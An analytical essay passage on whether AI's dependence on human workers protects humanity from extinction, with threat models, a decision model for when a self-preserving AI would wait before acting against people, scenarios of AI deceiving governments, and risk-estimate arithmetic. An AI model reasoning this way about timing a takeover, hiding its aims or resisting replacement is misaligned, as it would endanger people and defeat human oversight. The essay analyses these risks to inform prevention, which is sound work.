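Some sceptics think AI will need people more or less permanently. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues that minds cannot exist without bodies, and that people maintain the only body AI has. It says there is no evidence that anything except aeons of evolution can produce a body that sustains itself, and that the best way to create artificial life would be to make an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years.

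This requirement is too strict. The AI's "body" could be an industrial economy, which already repairs and replaces its own equipment using human labour as one of the inputs. Machines would have to take over that labour, which is difficult, but engineers have made visible progress on it within a few years.

A more serious objection is that dependence on people could stop protecting them years before the AI was self-sufficient. The AI only has to be confident that it could become self-sufficient after people die, using old chips and salvaged equipment in the meantime.

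Waiting is also risky for the AI. People might discover its aims and shut it down, or another company might build an AI with different goals that gets control first. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of recovering if everyone dies now. Suppose also that it would take *T* years to become self-sufficient, and that in each of those years there is a chance *s* that people or a rival stop it for good. If success is certain once it is self-sufficient, waiting works with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*T*</sup>. An AI that cares only about its long-term survival does better to wait as long as

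*p* < (1 − *s*)<sup>*T*</sup>

The table shows how high *p* would have to be before waiting stopped being the better choice. The yearly risks are illustrative.

| Yearly risk of being stopped | 3 years to self-sufficiency | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | 0.002% |

For an AI in 2026, the chance of recovery, *p*, is close to zero, because existing robots could not keep themselves working, let alone the power stations. The dependence argument therefore holds in nearly every cell. It would weaken quickly if robots became good enough to repair and build one another from salvage. An AI that put its chance of recovery at 50% and faced a 10% yearly risk would still wait if it expected to be self-sufficient in three years, but not if it expected that to take ten.

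The bottom row is plausible because companies replace their leading models every few months. Whether an AI counts replacement as a loss depends on what it values. If it cares about a goal and expects the next model to share that goal, it loses little by being replaced. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, the AIs try to give the next generation goals that match their own, which would remove much of the pressure to hurry.

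The comparison also leaves out a peaceful option. An AI that mainly wanted to keep running could earn money online, rent servers and avoid attention. It would then benefit from human society continuing.

### An AI that ignores its future, or misjudges it

Heninger considers the possibility that an AI might not care whether it doomed itself. He replies that the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power also assumes long-term goals. That reason, known as *instrumental convergence*, is that many different goals would lead an AI to stay running and gather resources. If an AI has no long-term goals, the dependence argument doesn't apply, but the AI also has less reason to want people out of the way.

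That seems right for most short-term goals, though not all. An AI with a task to finish by Friday needs power only until Friday. If people were likely to interrupt the task, the prospect of the grid failing the following week would not restrain it. Heninger also acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an intelligent machine might do something similar. He considers this a smaller problem than an AI that kills to gain power, but does not dismiss it.

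Nobody is sure how strongly future AI will care about its own survival. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) describes two ways it could come to do so. Developers might build in self-preservation on purpose, for a long space mission or for managing a power grid over many years. Or an AI might conclude that it has to survive to achieve some other goal. Yamakawa developed both possibilities in conversation with ChatGPT, so they are reasonable ideas but not evidence about how often either will happen.

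An AI could also care about its future and still get the facts wrong. It might overestimate how long the grid would last, or how easily its robots could learn to make photoresist. Heninger's untested AI would be especially prone to such errors, because it would have no failures to learn from. Its mistake would destroy the AI but would not save any people.

The danger of misjudgement increases with the number of AIs that could act alone. Suppose 20 AI systems each had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they could manage without people. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one made this mistake would be 64%. The chance would be lower if the systems had learned from the same data, since they would tend to be right or wrong together. An AI could also wait longer than it needed to, but one overconfident system might be enough to do the damage, even if the others were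 cautious.

### When people cause the deaths

AI's dependence on people offers no protection if a person decides to cause the deaths and uses AI as a tool. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* identified malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century. According to the study, both are unlikely but would be apocalyptic.

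Someone planning a biological catastrophe would also depend on other people, if only for food, but such dependence does not stop everyone, as Heninger's example of murder-suicide shows. An AI they asked for help might not consider its own survival, because it might only be answering questions one at a time. If it refused, that would be because its developers had trained it to, not because it needed power-station workers. The argument that dependence protects people also does not apply to a natural pandemic.

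### Companies may remove the dependence themselves

Lee gives good reasons to think an AI could not build its own industry in secret. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagined a hostile AI trying to build a robot army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory in almost any developed country, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would see what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. An AI would meet much the same obstacles if it tried to build a secret chip industry.

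Readers raised some fair objections. One pointed out that a person can earn money remotely and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit, so an AI could do the same. Another noted that software already tells workers in large warehouses what to pack. These examples show that an AI could get many small jobs done without attracting attention, but they are less convincing as evidence that it could run a steelworks this way.

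But the AI may not need to hide anything. If companies automate their own work as eagerly as Cotra expects, they will build the industry for it. She thinks AI companies might even take over any part of the chain that held back from automating. The permits would then be genuine, and the chief executive who met local officials would be a real person with an ordinary business plan.

This also weakens Heninger's point about testing. If a company puts AI in charge of a mine or a chip factory, the AI finds out whether it can do the work. People would notice such tests but have no reason for alarm, because they would see them as products. How much of Heninger's point remains depends on whether Lee is right that companies will automate 95% to 99% of each job and hire someone for the rest. If so, AI would get plenty of practice at the automated part and almost none at the rest, which is the part it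 would need to test.

Rapid automation makes an AI less likely to act against people before it can do without them, because an AI that expects companies to make it self-sufficient within three years has a strong reason to wait. But it also shortens the time during which the AI's dependence on people protects them.

### RAND's four requirements

Vermeer's team at RAND asked what an AI would have to be able to do to cause human extinction, rather than what it would want. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, three dangers that people often regard as existential. They did not count a collapse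 of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived who could revive the species.

The team could not fully confirm its hypothesis. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, although both would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident. The study identified four things an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
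- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

According to the team, an AI that lacked any of these four would fail. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team considered AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at the time, but able to do great damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

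The last requirement resembles Heninger's argument, but the reason for it is different. Heninger's argument is that an AI needs people if it wants a future. RAND's reason is that a collapse of society would leave survivors, so the AI would have to keep running after the collapse to make humans extinct. This partly covers a case that Heninger's argument leaves open, an AI that doesn't care about its future, because even an AI willing to destroy itself would fail if it stopped running too soon.

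RAND's fourth requirement is also much weaker than self-sufficiency. An AI would have to keep working until the last survivors were gone, which might take years, but it would not have to make chips. A solar-powered data centre could run for that long without repairs. But it would lack a way to act on the world outside, because a computer with no robots and no working communications can do very little. The requirement therefore depends more on robots than on chip factories.

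### Taking over without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could gain control without killing everyone and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. People who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory also objected that the study covered only three dangers, although an AI more intelligent than the researchers might think of others.

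It is a little unfair to criticise RAND's study for not covering takeover, because RAND had chosen to study extinction. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI would not start with an army in place. Still, the Observatory's reply shows a gap in how people use the study. RAND's four requirements sound like things an AI must have all at once, but an AI that was already in control could take its time acquiring the ability to carry on without people, and have people build what it needed.

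Cotra likewise thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. She therefore warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place.

Heninger answers that an AI would have to win over or coerce everyone with the relevant skills. These people live all over the world and have different loyalties, so he thinks controlling them would be much harder than controlling a small, chosen group. This is a good objection if the AI has to command each worker individually, but a weaker one if people keep going to work anyway. A transformer factory's employees need wages, orders and electricity, and they might not know or care who was ultimately in charge.

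The writer Gregory Stock goes further, arguing that a superintelligence would not need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it, according to Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. This may be true as long as people are cheaper or better than robots at enough jobs, but his argument gives no reason to expect the arrangement to last after that.

AI could also depend on some people without depending on everyone. If it needed 50 million workers, it would need about 0.6% of the world's population. Even if it needed a billion, Stross's upper figure, about seven-eighths of humanity would not be needed as workers. In practice, if everyone else died, the AI would lose much of its workforce too, because workers rely on farmers, doctors and families, and would be unlikely to cooperate with whatever had killed the others. But dependence would protect people much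 less reliably from oppression, or from a disaster that killed a large minority, than from extinction.

### Two stories about timing

In two of the best-known accounts of AI causing extinction, the machines first become independent of people. One is AI 2027, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of human-level AI, but that their median estimates were later. In one of the scenario's two endings, developers keep racing, and the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and build robots. The AI deceives the government about its aims. It acts against people only once there are enough robots to replace them, and then carries on industrialising.

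In this story the AI acts as the dependence argument predicts, but people still die. Their government willingly builds the robots because it is competing with China, so the AI has to hide little about the factories except what it plans to do once they are finished.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people in the story stay alive and rely increasingly on the AI while it secures its position. The AI's industry then grows until the planet is no longer fit for people, without a coordinated strike. This fits a premise that The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists among the book's main ones, that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.

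In *AI 2027*, independence from people lets the AI decide whether to kill them. In the book's scenario, the growth of an independent industry itself kills people, and the AI may never have to decide that they should die. Heninger's objection works well against Yudkowsky's earlier image of everyone dropping dead in the same second in something like today's society. It has little force against either later scenario, because in both people are alive for as long as the AI needs them.

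Both stories show that someone can fully accept the dependence argument and still expect extinction. They are not evidence that machines could run industry alone, because they assume a very capable AI and hard engineering that goes well. If the argument is sound, AI's dependence on people delays the danger, and how much the delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

### Keeping AI dependent on purpose

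If dependence protects people, they could try to preserve it. In Understanding AI, Lee suggested that the better way to prevent a takeover might be to keep people firmly in control of the physical world, because an AI that turned against them would start with no workforce, infrastructure or natural resources of its own. When a reader objected that Europeans had conquered North America, Lee replied that they won with weapons they had brought, and that without modern tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

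His readers tried to turn the idea into rules. One proposed banning robots dexterous enough to repair power lines or replace servers, partly to protect jobs. Another preferred to allow such robots but require an on-site human operator to control them, with each operator controlling up to ten. The first reader answered that the rule would have to work worldwide, against strong economic incentives to cheat, and that inspectors could detect a dexterous hand more easily than a wireless connection.

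On paper, the operator rule would keep AI dependent on many people. If 100 million robots worked around the clock, with one operator for every ten, they would need 10 million operators on duty at any time and 40 to 50 million in total to cover all shifts. That is about as many people as Cotra guesses AI needs now.

But a legal requirement would disappear with the people who enforced it. If everyone died, a robot physically able to work alone could do so as soon as an AI changed its software. Only the machines' physical limits would remain, such as grippers too clumsy to replace a motor. The ban on dexterous robots is therefore much better suited to keeping AI dependent on people, but it is also much more expensive. Another reader thought the cost was too high and argued for giving AI goals that match people's instead, which would keep the benefits of robots.

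Dependence also gives people leverage, because they can refuse to work. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies all need human labour and fail if people choose to leave. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can order. Full automation would remove this check, and people could lose it gradually without any AI planning to take it. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* treats such "gradual disempowerment" as a second route to extinction, alongside the sudden one in *AI 2027*.

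People would find it hard to use the leverage they had over an AI that depended on them. An AI that needed 50 million workers would not need any particular one of them. A technician who walked out would achieve nothing unless thousands of others did the same, and they would all have to know that something was wrong. An AI with money could offer higher wages to those who stayed. People also depend on the same power stations, so they could not cut off the AI's electricity for long without harming themselves.

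Yamakawa argues that as long as AI cannot sustain itself, people can use their physical work to bargain with it and build a relationship that benefits both. People might therefore deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this advantage. But Yamakawa warns that if AI systems want to go on existing, such a delay could entrench the conflict between them and people. The conflict might be avoidable if AI could openly promote the technologies it needs to sustain itself.

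Suppose an AI faces a 10% yearly risk of being stopped. If people extend its wait from 10 years to 30, the minimum chance of recovery at which it would act instead of waiting falls from 35% to 4%. Delay is therefore safe only if it also keeps the AI's chance of recovery very low, as a shortage of capable robots would. Slowing new chip factories while robots spread everywhere could be worse than doing nothing. People could also make waiting more attractive by lowering the risk to the AI, for instance by storing retired models instead of deleting them. This would work only if the AI believed the promise and were safe to keep.

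Yamakawa's paper also estimates how long people might keep their leverage. It lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, such as self-repair and a sustainable energy supply. It uses several language models to rate how hard each would be to achieve with different amounts of human help, on a scale from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). Yamakawa concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take over a century at 2024 levels of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably. The ratings are only the opinions of language models, so the estimate of a century deserves little weight. The claim that human help would speed up the process is more believable, and people have leverage over the pace because of that help.

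### Signs of growing self-sufficiency

Cotra argues that an AI trying to take over in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for them. If an AI agent bought spare parts or arranged a power supply without being asked, that would be an obvious warning. Most signs would be less clear, because a company trying to save money would do many of the same things.

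Besides the number of people that the AI production chain needs, Cotra and Lee discuss more specific indicators. Cotra wants a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and would like to know whether somebody could build a great one for $100 million or whether nobody knows how. Lee sees humanoid robots as the early warning sign. If robotics advances quickly but companies still buy few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remain essential for the jobs between the machines. If companies start using humanoids in a growing share of all jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100% after a decade or so.

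Robots that repair other robots without help would be the most informative sign of whether dependence on people still protects them. This ability would raise an AI's chance of recovery long before anyone had automated a lithography machine. Another sign would be how long a mine, power station or data centre can run with nobody on site, especially if it has its own electricity. Fanuc's robot factory can run unattended for 30 days at a stretch, but with parts and power from outside.

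Few companies publish figures on how much their automated sites depend on staff, and many may not know. An owner could find out by sending the staff of one site home for a month and recording everything that failed, but the test would also give that information to the AI running the site.

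## What dependence does to estimates of extinction risk

A month without staff would show how much one site depends on people. It is harder to estimate how much AI's overall dependence on people reduces the risk of human extinction, because published estimates of AI risk measure different things. Three probabilities are easy to confuse: that AI will take over, that humans will die out, and that machines will keep running afterwards.

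An AI takeover, human extinction and industry that runs without people need not happen together. An AI might take control and then employ people in its power stations for centuries. A rash AI might kill everyone and stop running a few days later when the grid failed. After a natural pandemic, robots might keep industry going even though no AI had taken over.

### What the surveys measure

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered in September 2026 that leading AI researchers calculate the risk of human extinction. But the figures in the article, of 10%, 20% or far more, are odds of an AI "catastrophe". Researchers call such a figure *p(doom)*. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some researchers use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

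The newest large expert survey defines its outcome more precisely, but that outcome is not extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2%. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

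Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, and it would count whether or not AI had taken over. The 10% is therefore a rough upper limit on the median expert's estimate of the risk of sudden extinction, which could be far lower.

An older survey of 2,778 AI researchers included questions more directly about extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". A researcher who expected AI to rule over people permanently could have counted that as equally bad. Gizmodo left the "equivalently bad outcome" out of its headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

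Academic papers also blur the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. His definition includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain this definition in a footnote but cite his one in six as the probability of human extinction.

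Growiec and Prettner also cite an estimate for something much closer to literal extinction. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. These forecasters may be too optimistic, since they would lose no points for wrongly predicting survival if everyone died.

The table shows which outcomes each estimate would count.

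| Estimate | AI rules permanently but nobody dies | An AI disaster quickly kills a fifth of humanity | Everyone dies because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, if over 10% die within five years |
| Survey of 2,778 researchers | If the respondent thinks it equally bad | Probably not | Yes |
| Ord | If it destroys most of humanity's potential | Only if civilisation never recovers | Yes |
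| Metaculus | No | No | Yes |

None of these estimates covers whether machines would carry on afterwards.

### From takeover to extinction

To see what dependence does, one has to split the risk into steps. Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*<sub>1</sub>), that it takes over (*p*<sub>2</sub>), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and that an AI whose goals were good at first fails to correct them when circumstances change (*p*<sub>4</sub>). Then

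p(doom) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the separate steps, so they illustrate the formula with their own guesses.

The formula has no step for whether AI still needs people, because "doom" here covers both extinction and permanent loss of power. "Takeover" is also broad, and includes cases where people willingly hand decisions to AI and cases where the AI then governs well.

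Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if AI seized practically all power against its developers' intentions. Greenblatt guesses that such a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and that the chance of everyone dying within 300 years would be about 25%. Of that 25%, he attributes 15 percentage points to AI's industry expanding until the planet is no longer habitable, about 5 to deaths during the takeover itself, and 4 to an AI that actively wants people dead.

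The figure isn't higher because keeping people alive would take the AI little time and few resources. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even an AI that cared very slightly about people might spare them. One reader accepted this reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%, whereas Greenblatt puts it at about 85%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

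These are guesses about the motives of future AIs, but Greenblatt's breakdown helps show how dependence on people affects the risk. Industrial expansion, the largest of the three risks, can kill people only once AI can expand industry without them. An AI that took over while it still needed human miners and electricians would at first pose only the two smaller risks.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, instead looked for past events that resemble an AI takeover or extinction. He also found that the expected degree of AI control over the world far exceeded the odds of extinction. He describes the exercise as rough and its judgements as subjective.

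### When AI might be self-sufficient

How much of the takeover risk comes before AI is self-sufficient depends on when that happens, and few people have published a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

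Lee's dates are much later. In his discussion with Cotra, he gave less than a 10% chance that it would happen within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will get much better at learning unfamiliar jobs. It also allows for a route through tiny self-copying machines. Lee relies more on the example of delivery robots and self-driving cars, which have spread slowly because someone has to raise the money, build the factories and get permission.

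Ten years leaves little room for delay. Even if humanoid output doubled every year from its 2026 level and each robot lasted five years, about 100 million would be working at the end of 2036, and they would also have to be far more capable than today's. A smaller AI population could manage with fewer robots. But Lee's figure of less than 10% within 20 years seems too low, given that humanoid output roughly tripled in one year and AI is improving so quickly. A date between the two medians seems more likely than either.

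Cotra reviewed some of her other predictions in August 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics, where it could perhaps organise a child's birthday party but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. She did not think she should automatically raise her odds of more extreme events, partly because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. None of the tasks required a robot, so her results are weak evidence about self-sufficiency. Lee has apparently not revised his figures.

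### Why forecasts of mental work don't settle it

Most forecasts of "powerful AI" are about work a person could do at a desk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100, and expected this to happen by 2050 if it happened at all. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, uses a similar milestone in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where the AI has to match top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks".

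Planned Obsolescence warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. Adding physical work to the definition is a large change. Denain and Rivière point out that developers can copy software, but somebody has to build each robot. Robots also lag behind software in what they can do. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) finds that companies already use robots commercially for navigation tasks, such as delivering food or carrying goods through warehouses, but not for most industrial and household tasks.

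Suppose AI matched the best experts at all mental work in 2028 and designed a robot as capable as a person by 2030. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass production would put a large robot workforce between 2040 and 2050. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, the number of robots reaches hundreds of millions in about eight years, which would be 2038. Both estimates are later than Cotra's 2036, though an AI population that needed only a few million robots could be ready sooner.

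Mental ability still matters, because a very capable AI could improve the robots, plan the factories and learn the missing skills faster than people could. It brings self-sufficiency forward, but nobody knows by how much. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that when the AI 2027 forecasters revised their dates, they gave a new one for superintelligence but none for when AI might destroy humanity. They have since moved their dates for expert-level AI earlier again, but that alone doesn't mean the robots will arrive earlier by the same amount.

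### A century, according to chatbots

The longest published estimate is a century or more, which Yamakawa reached in 2024 from ratings of 21 technologies by versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. ChatGPT also helped draw up the list of technologies. The models rated each one in four situations: with people on hand, with people helping remotely, with AI alone on Earth, and with AI alone in space.

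In four of the five runs, the technologies became harder to achieve as human help decreased. The fifth run, the second one with Gemini, put the four situations in the opposite order, with space the easiest. It implied that AI alone in space could achieve most of the technologies within a few decades. Since Gemini reversed its order between runs, the ratings probably depend heavily on chance or on details of the prompt. The agreement among the other four runs is not strong evidence, because three came from versions of ChatGPT, which were probably trained on much of the same text.

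The figure of a century comes largely from the rating scale. Its top level meant possibly more than a century, so a model that rated self-replication as extremely difficult was also predicting a century. The list also includes judging actions by human ethical standards, which an AI could run a power station without doing, yet this ability received the highest rating when no people were there to help.

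Yamakawa admits that such predictions are not very credible, but adds that human forecasts without a clear argument may be no better. Language models have since become better forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one finished 33rd among 1,130 people in a spring 2026 forecasting contest, though also 33rd among the 54 who took part most fully. People can check contest forecasts soon afterwards, but nobody has been able to check a model's forecast of how long self-replicating industry will take, so there is no record of how well models answer such questions.

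### A worked example

Let *T* be the chance that AI takes over, and let *s* be the share of that risk that falls before AI is self-sufficient. If extinction follows an early takeover with probability *e*<sub>1</sub> and a later one with probability *e*<sub>2</sub>, then

extinction risk = *T* × [*s* × *e*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*) × *e*<sub>2</sub>]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI takeover has a 10% chance, and that extinction follows 5% of takeovers that happen before AI is self-sufficient and 50% of those that happen after. If 40% of the takeover risk comes before self-sufficiency, extinction risk is 10% × (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50%), or 3.2%. If 90% comes before, extinction risk is 0.95%. Having more of the takeover risk fall while AI still depends on people cuts extinction risk by more than two-thirds, even though takeover is just as likely.

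This result assumes that an AI which still needs people will rarely kill them all. If early takeovers led to extinction 30% of the time, because AI might act rashly or expect to recover using salvage, the two results would be 4.2% and 3.2%, and dependence would make much less difference. The effect also depends on how often later takeovers lead to extinction. With Greenblatt's 25% instead of 50% for later takeovers, and 5% again for early ones, the results are 1.7% and 0.7%.

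The disagreement between Cotra and Lee can matter more than any of these changes. Suppose the 10% takeover risk were spread evenly over the next 50 years. If AI became self-sufficient after ten years, a fifth of the risk would come before that, and extinction risk would be 4.1%. If self-sufficiency took 50 years, extinction risk would be 0.5%. An even spread is unlikely, though. Someone who expects AI to be capable of taking over by 2030 would put much of the risk before self-sufficiency, even on Cotra's dates.

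The calculation so far also assumes that the outcome of an early takeover is settled at once. But an AI that took over in 2030 and spared people because it needed them might still be in control when it stopped needing them. Suppose 5% of early takeovers led to extinction immediately. In the rest, suppose the AI had an 80% chance of keeping control until it was self-sufficient, and then a 50% chance of causing extinction. The chance of extinction after an early takeover would be 5% + 95% × 80% × 50%, or 43%. Overall extinction risk would be 4.7% if 40% of the takeover risk came early and 4.4% if 90% did. Over a period as long as Greenblatt's 300 years, dependence would therefore mainly delay extinction, unless people used the time to regain control.

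Disagreement about the overall danger is larger still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI tried to work out why. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. In the first example above, moving half of the takeover risk to before self-sufficiency changed the answer by a factor of about three. Evidence that AI can run a steelworks would only slightly increase the concern of someone who thinks takeover is almost impossible.

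Whether machines carry on after human extinction depends even more on timing. Suppose they recover after 10% of the extinctions that happen before they are self-sufficient and carry on after 95% of those that happen later. The table applies these figures to the four main cases, again assuming a 10% chance of takeover and a 50% chance of extinction if the takeover happens after self-sufficiency.

| Takeover risk that comes early | Chance of extinction after an early takeover | Extinction risk | Chance of extinction with machines carrying on |
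|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 30% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 30% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

The top and bottom rows have the same extinction risk, but machines would carry on after about nine in ten of the extinctions in the top row and fewer than one in four in the bottom row. The two rows are equally bad to someone who cares only about human survival, but someone who thinks the machines might have value of their own would prefer the top row.

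## Whether surviving machines would be a successor

Some people would find consolation in the thought that machines would keep running if everyone died, while others would think it made no difference. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether a machine can be conscious, and partly about what makes human civilisation worth continuing.

### Outlasting, maintaining and succeeding

A *successor* is a non-human population that carries on something of value from human civilisation after humans are gone, for example by reading a library and adding to it. A solar-powered garden light that still comes on at dusk after its owner has died is not a successor, because it has only outlasted its owner. A robot that keeps the library dry and copies its contents onto fresh disks does more, because it maintains something people made, but it is still not a successor.

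Preserving what people made doesn't require a successor, since a sealed vault could do it even if nobody ever opened it. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, quotes a 2011 workshop report that listed "creating a legacy for the human species" separately from surviving disasters on Earth.

Writers on AI succession have proposed four main conditions for a successor: it can sustain itself, it descends from human culture, people share its values or would at least find them worthwhile, and it is conscious. Few of these writers require all four.

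The least controversial requirement for a successor is that it be self-sustaining. In a discussion of *Alignment and Succession* on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought it would be crazy to want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from 2024, because the result would be "not even self-sustaining". But they could imagine people one day preferring a compassionate, poetic later model to biological children. Yamakawa notes that people who see AI as humanity's successor might help it become self-sustaining.

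### Machines as descendants

The best-known version of the idea that machines could be humanity's descendants is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to match and then surpass human intelligence, and he considered them humanity's children because they would inherit its culture, though not its genes. In a later book he wrote that humanity should give these machines every advantage, then bow out when it could no longer contribute.

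In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that future human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants". He reasons that natural selection favours instincts that protect descendants, even very different ones, so fighting such AIs would be an evolutionary mistake. In his view, people fear AI and compare it to an alien invasion because they evolved to fear powerful strangers.

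*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread and evolve), accuses Hanson of missing a basic distinction. The obvious candidate is the distinction between genes and culture. Parents' protective instincts evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and an AI trained on human writing carries none. A gene that led people to give way to machines would disappear with those people. Hanson's evolutionary argument therefore fails, although people might still care about cultural descendants for other reasons.

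Descent is also a very weak condition. Any AI that learned from human text meets it, including one that killed everybody.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Lovely, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

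1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will take over. He sees this as one of the great stages of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things can reproduce without understanding how their own intelligence works, but designers would understand the minds they built and could change them in new ways. Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to regard those minds as offspring to be proud of or as something horrifying.

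Patel accepted all four steps but was not much reassured by AI's kinship with humans. The Nazis were human too, he said, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He would rather give AI good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton replied that change should also be voluntary rather than imposed.

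The four steps show at most that AI will end up with most of the power. They don't show that people will disappear, or that anyone should welcome their disappearance. Sutton makes the second claim separately in the talk summary *The future of AI* (2026), which calls AI the inevitable next step for the universe and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. But a pandemic that killed everyone would be an involuntary change, so by Sutton's own standard, the surviving machines might be successors, but people would have no reason to celebrate how it happened.

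### Whether anyone has to be conscious

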